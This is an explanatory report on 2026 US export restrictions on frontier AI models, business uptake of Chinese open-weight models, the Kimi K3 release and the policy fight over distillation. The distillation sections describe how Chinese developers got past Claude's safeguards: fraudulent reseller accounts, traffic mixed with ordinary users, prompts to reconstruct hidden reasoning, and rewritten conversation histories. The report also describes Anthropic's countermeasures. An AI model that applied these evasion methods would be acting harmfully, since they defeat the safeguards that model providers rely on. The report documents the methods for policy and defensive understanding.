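Chen and Soni cite a study by the think tank RAND, based on website traffic in 135 countries, which found that language models from China increased their share from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The US government had not cut off customers' access to any American model at the time, which suggests that a good, cheap release can produce such a surge by itself.

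Some foreign users lost access to Claude for reasons unrelated to the order. Goldman Sachs stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models in April, and JPMorgan Chase did the same in mid-June, both based on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms of use, according to *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026). Those terms already restricted use in China, and the banks' decisions covered more than Fable 5.

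### What Ramp's customers paid for

Ramp processes card payments and bills for American companies, so it can see which AI suppliers they pay. Its sample covers roughly 70,000 businesses, according to WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026). To estimate the use of open and Chinese models, Ramp counts companies that pay for model-serving platforms, which each offer hundreds of models.

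The figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

| Share of businesses paying in 2026 | January | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-serving platforms, among businesses that buy AI | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anthropic, among all businesses | – | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| OpenAI, among all businesses | – | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

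The first row counts only businesses that buy AI, so it looks too large next to the other rows. Among all businesses, 3.6% paid for a model-serving platform in August, and about twelve times as many paid Anthropic.

The restrictions did not noticeably speed up the growth of these platforms. Their share rose by an average of 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June, and by 0.3 points a month over the next two months. Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 points in June, the month it had to withdraw its best model. The data may be too early to show what large companies decided. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Chen and Soni that moving a company's AI systems usually takes several months.

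Companies also rarely replaced an American supplier. In June, 96.4% of those paying for a model-serving platform also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The median company using these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median AI buyer and 21% more than in May. Ramp concluded that cheaper models may be letting these companies do more with AI instead of reducing their bills.

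The measure may overstate or understate adoption of open models. It counts customers who use a platform only for closed models, so Ramp thinks actual adoption is probably lower. But it presumably leaves out companies that run a model on their own machines or pay for one as part of a larger cloud bill. Some companies also buy directly from Chinese developers. DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending software in early June, before the order, and Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, stressed that these companies were sending data to DeepSeek itself.

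Customer counts also don't show how much the heaviest users spend. Ramp (2026) found in an earlier study that about 1,900 customers spent $260 million on model hosting and serving in the last quarter of 2025, an average of about $137,000 per company. The total was equal to 60% of what Ramp's customers spent on direct use of the closed models. Hosting was therefore already a substantial business with few customers well before Washington restricted Fable 5.

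Anthropic's annualised revenue also kept growing, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Willison's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report. New customers may have made up for the loss of some old ones, but a large loss of business would be hard to reconcile with a 38% rise.

In its first month back, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI tokens and 23% of spending. Kharazian attributes Fable 5's lower share to its price, which was about twice Sol's, and argues that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. Fear of another shutdown could also have contributed, but customers bought Sol even though the government had restricted it too.

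Kharazian had told NPR that American companies would respond to the cheap Chinese models, and they soon did. By August, according to Ramp, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced a series of price cuts, and the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens had fallen to $0.68, from $1.15 in March.

### How much a backup model helps

Oren Michels of Barndoor AI told AFP in July that a product that needs one particular frontier model becomes "a whole lot less reliable" if that model can suddenly disappear. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, enough to reduce a year's availability to about 95%. Cloud companies often promise their business customers 99.9%, which allows less than nine hours offline a year.

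A backup helps only if it can do the work. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks a day, or 365,000 a year, and 19,000 of them fall during a shutdown.

| Share of the tasks the backup can do | Tasks completed in the year | Share completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 346,000 | 94.8% |
| Half | 355,500 | 97.4% |
| Nine-tenths | 363,100 | 99.5% |
| All | 365,000 | 100% |

The best backup also depends on what causes the shutdown. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available in June, but a wider order could have removed it too. An open-weight model running on the customer's own machines would keep working under such an order, but it might handle fewer of the hardest tasks.

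A company also has to estimate how likely another shutdown is. If a manager thinks there is a 10% chance each year of losing a model for 19 days, and each lost day would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $38,000 a year. A backup that can do half the work is worth about $19,000 a year. A small company that could not survive a 19-day stoppage should be willing to pay more, for the same reason people insure their houses.

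The damage in June was probably small. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, pointed out that most companies had not built anything important on Fable 5, because it was so new. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) said more dramatically that any company with automation built on Fable 5 "lost its engine in an afternoon". But the article also gives the model's age as nine days, when it had been out for only three.

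Forrester warned that the next shutdown might affect a model customers had used for much longer. It advised companies to test backups and list every process that depends on a single model. It also advised them to check the software they buy, since a supplier may have built its product on a model without planning for the loss of that model. Gartner, another research firm, told executives to pay for backups now and called this "expensive but necessary".

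There is some evidence that companies started planning, though both firms sell advice and so benefit when clients worry. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* that many people were now "planning better than what they ever did". The options Wieczorek described included older models, open weights, and a mix of cloud and in-house systems.

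Forrester called it "wrong" to respond by switching to a foreign provider, because a European or Chinese model is exposed to another government's export controls. This objection applies well to renting a model from a company in Beijing, but it is much weaker for weights that a customer has already downloaded. Forrester also recommended exploring models that companies can run locally.

### Why most users rent open models

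A small open model is fairly cheap to run. North Mini Code, which the Canadian company Cohere released on June 9, has 30 billion weights and runs on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, according to The New Stack. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7-Code is far larger, with a trillion weights and a download of about 595 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves only 45 gigabytes for the text of everyone using the model. A busy company would need chips with more memory or a second server.

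The cost depends heavily on how much the company uses the machine. For example, if it rents a server with eight suitable chips at $3 per chip per hour, running it all year costs about $210,000. Moonshot charges $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens for the same model, which averages $1.71 per million if the company uses three input tokens for every output token. At that price, the company would have to process about 340 million tokens a day before the rented server became cheaper.

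Two engineers at $200,000 each would raise the annual bill to about $610,000 and the break-even point to nearly a billion tokens a day. One server might not be fast enough to process that many. A company that wants reliability also needs a spare, since a broken server interrupts work just as an export order does.

Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures AI use, told Gordon that the only costs that matter for a downloaded model are "GPUs and energy" (chips and electricity). That may be nearly true for a technology company that already has the engineers. Other companies must also pay people to fix security flaws in the software that runs the model, control who can use it and keep logs, and they must provide their own filters.

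Most users therefore rent access to models run by a hosting company. NPR reports that many American customers reach Chinese models through hosts such as Featherless, in San Francisco, partly to keep their data in the United States. Airbnb told Gordon that it ran its Chinese models only through "approved U.S.-based service providers". A government can order such a host to stop offering a model, and its customers then keep access only if another host is still allowed to offer it.

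A company can use open weights as insurance more cheaply by keeping a copy of the model, renting a server for two days every three months to test it, and otherwise continuing to use Claude. At the same assumed price, eight days a year would cost about $4,600 plus the engineers' time. This fits the $19,000 budget in the earlier example, whereas a permanent server does not. However, many companies might need extra chips on the same day, and some would find none to rent.

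### What governments outside the United States did

The European Commission objected to the way the order treated allies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on June 14 that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He agreed that such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but called them a shared problem. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

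Virkkunen also called for the swift adoption of a package of laws to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that the package would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The Commission had presented it earlier in June and could now cite the order in support. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before the package can become law. That usually takes more than a year, so it was unlikely to be in force by December 2026.

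The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* on June 15, 2026. The note described the order as a significant step towards making it normal to cut foreigners off from services. Volt Europa, a pro-European party, went further in its *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5* and demanded a radical overhaul of Europe's digital infrastructure. Neither body can pass laws or spend public money on data centres.

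Within two days of the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be making a mistake if they did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He linked this to Canada's wider effort to depend less on trade with the United States. He had discussed AI with French President Emmanuel Macron for 45 minutes on the evening of the order and expected it to be a major subject at that week's G7 summit. His remarks did not include a budget or a contract.

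Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption to restore British access, and Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain had better connections than most countries because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, but British customers still lost access.

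On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, with £500 million for a fund for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government could hardly have arranged this investment in the four days since the order. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that no British model could compete with Fable 5 and that the gap would not close quickly.

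In Asia, some consultants thought the order had damaged trust in American suppliers. George Chen of the Asia Group told Gordon that the restrictions had "really backfired" and that countries such as India and Singapore could not plan around rules that changed from one day to the next. His opinion is not evidence of either government's policy. In Nikkei Asia, Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group worried that cheap open models might force American companies to lower their prices, which could leave them with too little money for investment and safety.

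The United States withdrew the controls on June 30, before any of these governments could have built an alternative. Foreign customers could buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models again in November, but they still had no guarantee of keeping access.

### Building alternatives or negotiating access

European researchers disagreed about whether their governments should build competing models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", in which European countries would invest together in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not think Europe could compete with Mythos or Fable 5, and proposed securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible threats over trade.

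Europe would be slow to build its own AI. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said it lacked large data centres and enough electricity. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe needed several AI developers of its own, because companies might stop publishing their models' weights, and the models users had already downloaded would then gradually fall behind newer ones.

A contract could take effect sooner. The Oxford Internet Institute suggested that public buyers demand continued access, a fallback if the supplier withdraws a service, and financial penalties if it becomes unavailable. These terms would encourage suppliers to plan for a shutdown. But they would not have kept Fable 5 online, because Anthropic would have faced US criminal penalties for obeying a European contract instead of the order. Suppliers would also try to exclude government orders from the contract's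 financial penalties. Röttger's trade threats address the problem of government orders better because they put pressure on the government that issues them.

The French developer Mistral had already been warning about this problem. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2025 that customers needed to be able to switch their AI on or off without another country deciding for them. In May 2026 he told French lawmakers that Europe had two years to build its own AI before it became permanently dependent. The Next Web argued that the shutdown had given organisations a reason to buy from Mistral, because its models have open weights. They would still have had to accept weaker models, since even Geiping, a fellow European, said Mistral had "fallen far behind".

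Cohere, based in Toronto, saw interest more quickly. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, reported a "huge number of inbounds", or inquiries, on the Monday after the order, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Businesses wanted to diversify, and governments outside the United States and China were worried about their own access. Augure, a smaller Toronto company, also reported more emails and requests. These inquiries are the best direct evidence that the order itself made customers look elsewhere, because they came within days. But both companies were promoting their own products, and Pineau named no customers and announced no contracts.

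Cohere could offer these customers control, since its systems can run on their own machines, but it had no model as capable as Fable 5. Its North Mini Code scored 27.6 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 51 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A government that wanted a strong model it could run itself would probably have had to choose a Chinese one and accept the political objections.

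## Kimi K3 and the dispute over restricting Chinese open models

On July 16, a week after the last of the US restrictions ended, Moonshot AI in Beijing launched Kimi K3, an open model that performed almost as well as the best closed ones. Within days the Trump administration was discussing a ban on Chinese open models. Companies that had adopted such models in case Washington restricted Claude again now had to worry that it might restrict these too.

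### A very large model at a higher price

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times the size of GLM-5.2. K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion weights (3.7%) are active at a time. Unlike GLM-5.2, it accepts images.

Customers could use K3 only as a service for the first eleven days, until Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised. According to Willison (2026), the download is 1.56 terabytes, barely larger than GLM-5.2's, because Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in about four bits each instead of sixteen.

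Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked groups of 64 or more AI chips. At $3 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for a smaller Kimi model, 64 chips would cost about $1.7 million a year. K3 can run on fewer chips, but most customers would have to rent access to it from a hosting company.

The scores below come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Two tests use Elo ratings, and the rest are scored out of 100.

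| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| DeepSWE | Difficult programming tasks | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | Professional work | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 | 1,593 | 1,510 |
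| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | Long office projects | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 | 1,354 | 1,260 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert-level questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | – |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on five of the six tests, and Fable 5 beat K3 on all but SWE-Marathon. That test is a poor comparison because Fable 5's safeguards sent 35% of the tasks to a weaker model. Moonshot also ran K3 on a recalibrated version of the test but copied GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai, which exaggerates the gap between the two Chinese models.

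The AA-Briefcase scores are more reliable because Artificial Analysis produced them. At those ratings, Fable 5 would beat K3 in about 55% of comparisons, compared with 86% against GLM-5.2. A company that needed Fable 5 for long office projects therefore had a good open replacement by late July.

K3 also came fourth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and was the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred K3's front-end code (for the visible part of a website or app) to that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nathan Lambert, who had put GLM-5.2 about seven months behind the best closed models, estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk to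 between three and five months.

Some people thought the reaction was overdone. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna was better than K3 and more reliable with facts. Others accused Chinese developers of tuning their models to do well on benchmarks. Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leading closed models.

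K3 also cost much more than earlier Chinese models, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder reported an average cost of $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. K3 was only about 10% cheaper per task than Sol, even though its output tokens cost half as much, presumably because it used more tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute.

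Price therefore explains K3's popularity less well than it explains GLM-5.2's. K3 helped open-weight developers more than double their share of spending on Vercel in July, but nobody could download its weights until the last five days of the month. Most early customers were therefore probably paying for a good model rather than for protection against losing access.

### The return of the ban proposals

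On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration was showing signs it could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had already considered several ways of discouraging their use in 2025:

- **Entity List:** The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI developers to its list of restricted companies.
- **Public warning:** The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director would publish an advisory about Chinese developers.
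- **Hosting rules:** An executive order would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- **Supply-chain rules:** The Commerce Department would use its powers over foreign technology against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these. Some of them had since left, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument. One of Axios' sources expected slower pressure rather than a formal ban: government purchasing rules, threats of listing, and public campaigns against American companies that used Chinese models. Such pressure could work on a bank or hospital, whose lawyers might reject a model that was legal but politically risky.

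Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same week. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, he supported open-source models but said the government would examine whether Chinese developers had stolen American technology. A post on X added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

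Axios wrote that putting a developer on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Z.ai's listing has had a much smaller effect, because American hosts can still offer GLM-5.2. Listing Moonshot would make its API legally risky and complicate its dealings with American hosts, but K3's published weights would remain usable.

Treasury sanctions could have broader effects. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that they would affect payments, hosting arrangements and licensing relationships with a blocked developer, and would raise hard questions for American companies with products built on Chinese weights. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence, so a user might have to ask whether relying on it counted as a prohibited dealing.

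### How distillation works

Both threats depended on the claim that Moonshot had copied American models by distillation. A developer distils a stronger model, the "teacher", into its own model, the "student", in roughly four steps:

1. It collects a large set of prompts on the skills it wants, such as fixing software.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws away bad answers, for instance code that fails an automatic test.
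4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more likely. The usual measure of error for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. If *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the error falls from 1.61 to 0.22. The developer repeats this over millions or billions of tokens until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

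A company that distils its own model can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, including likely words it didn't output. Someone using Claude through an API sees only the finished text, so they learn less from each answer. Closed developers also try to protect their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

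A teacher model can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error instead of copying answers. A student trained this way can outperform its teacher at some tasks, so K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end code does not rule out distillation.

Distillation is common. Anthropic describes it as legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors that use fraudulent accounts, break its terms of service and evade its ban on commercial use in China.

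### The accusations before K3

Anthropic made its main accusation on February 23, 2026, almost five months before K3's launch. It reported that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
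| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, using software tools, understanding images | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and using software tools | Request and network data, plus timing that matched its product plans |

The developers bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic looked for repetition. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set, even if each request, such as one to act as a data analyst, is harmless on its own.

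Anthropic's evidence that the campaigns took place is fairly detailed. The company published totals, methods and an approximate example of a prompt, but not the account records outsiders would need to check who was responsible. OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to an earlier Just Security article. Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, though that does not make the evidence false.

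The White House made the same accusation on April 23 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the memo went to the heads of federal agencies. Kratsios promised that the administration would share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties.

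The government also conceded in NSTM-4 that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

### The case against Moonshot

In a post on X on July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies.

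Kratsios did not publish the records behind these claims. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that NVIDIA's CEO disagreed with the accusation, but neither NVIDIA nor Moonshot answered requests for comment.

Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. How strongly this suggests distillation depends on what he meant by "watermarks". If Anthropic had hidden an unusual statistical pattern in Claude's answers and K3 reproduced it, distillation would be the obvious explanation. A Chinese model sometimes calling itself Claude would be much weaker evidence, because it could have learned this from the many Claude conversations people have posted online.

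OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious than either official, saying that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. He also considered distillation more of a technical problem than a policy one.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27, the day K3's weights were released. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dismissed the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models were coming out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

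### How much distillation explains

The ministry's argument about timing is partly right in K3's case. Fable 5 was on sale for three and a half days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 launched. Moonshot could not have trained a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in that time, so Fable 5 can only have influenced the final stages of training. The June 12 order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for more than half of the time between the two launches, which probably limited what Moonshot could copy.

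A few weeks could still have been useful. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that already had prompts, accounts and a training system could start using a new teacher model almost immediately. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models for months beforehand.

The number of messages doesn't settle the question either. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totaled 17 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the about 15.5 trillion used to train its earlier Kimi K2. But developers use most training tokens to teach a model general language and knowledge. They use a much smaller set of good examples to teach it to carry out long programming tasks, and 17 billion tokens from Claude could help a great deal with that.

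Distillation appears to have been only one influence on how well the accused companies' models perform. By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax exchanged about 87 times as many messages with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet by June their best models had the same score on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic, and the two models differ in other ways, but a developer evidently does not need millions of Claude's answers to match a competitor that has them.

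Moonshot also could not have obtained K3's design through distillation, because Claude's answers do not reveal Claude's architecture. Moonshot described new ways of handling long inputs and passing information between layers, and estimated that its changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2.

Before K3 came out, Lambert argued in a May essay (summarised in bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic*, 2026) that the phrase "distillation attacks" confused a standard training method with jailbreaking, false identities and breaches of contract. He worried that this confusion was producing laws against American companies that built on Chinese models.

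Just Security's article supports strong action against distillation but agrees that the public record does not show how much any Chinese developer relies on it. Most likely, Claude's outputs saved Moonshot time on K3, particularly in programming, while most of the model's general ability came from Moonshot's own training. If so, stopping distillation would somewhat slow the development of Chinese open models, but customers could still expect good new ones.

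### The arguments over a ban

Supporters of restrictions argue that Chinese developers will keep distilling American models as long as the penalties are small. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Supporters say only a government can impose penalties large enough to deter distillation.

They also worry about safety. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights spreads dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. Fear of hacking was a large part of the case for restrictions in July, although American and British government testers found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models.

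The dispute is also economic. American executives were warning that Chinese models threatened the business of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer may not recover the high cost of training a frontier model if a competitor gives away something nearly as good. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had by then become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

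That worry is reasonable, but it applies to American open models as well as Chinese ones. It is also a poor reason to protect current prices. Customers benefit when competition lowers prices, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already cutting theirs by August.

Opponents point out that a ban would be very hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* noted that companies can keep downloaded weights on their own systems.

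A ban would also hurt Americans more than Moonshot. The ChinaTechNews commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argued that developers elsewhere would keep using the models while American researchers fell behind. It also said a ban would damage AI safety talks with Beijing and leave the models available to attackers abroad. Moonshot earns nothing when people run K3's free weights privately, so banning that use would not punish it for distillation, and sanctions on its paid API would be a better penalty.

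On July 24 nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government in a letter not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, arguing that this would make American companies less competitive. Many of them had chosen these models to save money, so they had a financial interest in keeping access, but they also had good knowledge of what a ban would cost.

The administration seemed to want something between a ban and doing nothing. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned large-scale covert copying. This distinction would let officials punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open models in general, but they would have to prove which companies had copied what. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that finding unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

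Chip controls are another option. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, recommended that the government address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects. If Kratsios was right about the servers in Thailand, better enforcement of existing chip controls would have slowed K3 without taking anything away from American users.

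### Whether Anthropic would gain

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". He said they already had a duopoly in AI model revenue, clearly meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading developers or their allies had come forward with an idea for banning open models.

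Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain from a ban, because customers who could no longer use K3 would have fewer strong alternatives and the two companies would face less pressure to cut prices. Anthropic had also done more than anyone to publicise distillation, and the administration was now naming Fable as the stolen model, weeks after taking it offline.

Amodei answered that he objected to selling advanced chips to China, not to open models. This is mostly consistent with Anthropic's February post, which cites distillation as a reason for export controls on chips but does not call for a ban on using Chinese models. Anthropic says in the post that chip controls limit both ordinary training and large-scale distillation.

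But the same post warns that the danger "multiplies" when a developer publishes a distilled model's weights, so Anthropic is not neutral about open releases. Chip controls also help the company by weakening its Chinese competitors. Amodei's answer addresses the charge that he wanted to ban open models, but Anthropic still has a financial interest in the wider dispute.

OpenAI took a similar public position. Brockman told Fortune (2026) on July 23 that he did not support a ban, and he told Axios that he had not discussed one with the administration. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that lobbyists were meanwhile urging officials to treat open models as a security threat. Both companies' public statements count against Sacks's charge, but they cannot show what every lobbyist said in private.

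### What the government did next

The threats had led to little formal action by autumn. The administration finished its framework for reviewing new models in August and excluded open models from it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary agreement "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Chan thought the administration feared a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

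As of October 15, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The administration had also issued no broad new policy on distillation, so American companies remained free to use K3.

Congress was working on narrower measures:

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
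|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Require a public list of companies that extract American models, and allow sanctions on them | A House committee approved it on April 22 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, or software built on them | Two House members introduced it on October 1 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 | Stop the Pentagon from buying or using models linked to ten named Chinese companies | Still a proposal in mid-October |

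The model-theft bill would give officials 180 days to identify the companies responsible for the theft. They would then have to vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, but sanctions would be optional. Just Security's article favours this discretion because a president could offer to withhold sanctions if a Chinese developer stopped the theft. The same discretion would also let a president ignore the findings for the sake of a trade deal with Beijing.

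The purchasing bills could also affect American companies that build on Chinese models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had based a product on a Moonshot model. Under the FIREWALL Act, it could not sell that product to a federal agency. Harvey would have the same problem with the legal model it built on Kimi K3. A company with both government and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether, because maintaining two versions of its product would cost too much.

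The Senate provision covers "derivative models", including those that a company has made by further training or distilling a restricted model. This stops suppliers from renaming a Chinese model and selling it to the Pentagon. Officials would also face the same detection problem as Anthropic, because they would need to find out whether an American developer had trained its model on K3's answers.

### Anthropic's own defences

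Anthropic tightened its defences in October instead of waiting for the government. According to Zhou, it began blocking users from altering a conversation's history. API customers normally send the earlier messages with each request, so a distiller can rewrite them to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also prevented older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

A new two-stage system looks for attempts to extract Claude's abilities in bulk. Accounts that trigger it face bans, lower limits and charges for some malicious requests, even those that get no useful answer. Anthropic reported that the measures cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

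Anthropic estimated its false alarm rate at below 0.1%, which could still affect many people on a service of Claude's size. If the rate applied to accounts, one million honest accounts could produce up to 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures might disrupt legitimate users. A business that lost access by mistake would have another reason to want a model it could run itself.

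Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene. They are more precise than a ban because they make copying harder without affecting K3's users. But Anthropic can protect only its own models, and it warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other developers and cloud companies adopted similar defences.

### American open models

A stronger American open model would give customers published weights without the political risk of a Chinese supplier. OpenAI's gpt-oss and NVIDIA's Nemotron models already offered this with lower performance, and new companies began offering similar models during 2026.

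Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time. Reflection designed it for programming and other long tasks. NVIDIA had invested about $800 million in the company and was reportedly considering a larger stake or hiring its main team. NVIDIA can afford to support free models because people who run them need chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models.

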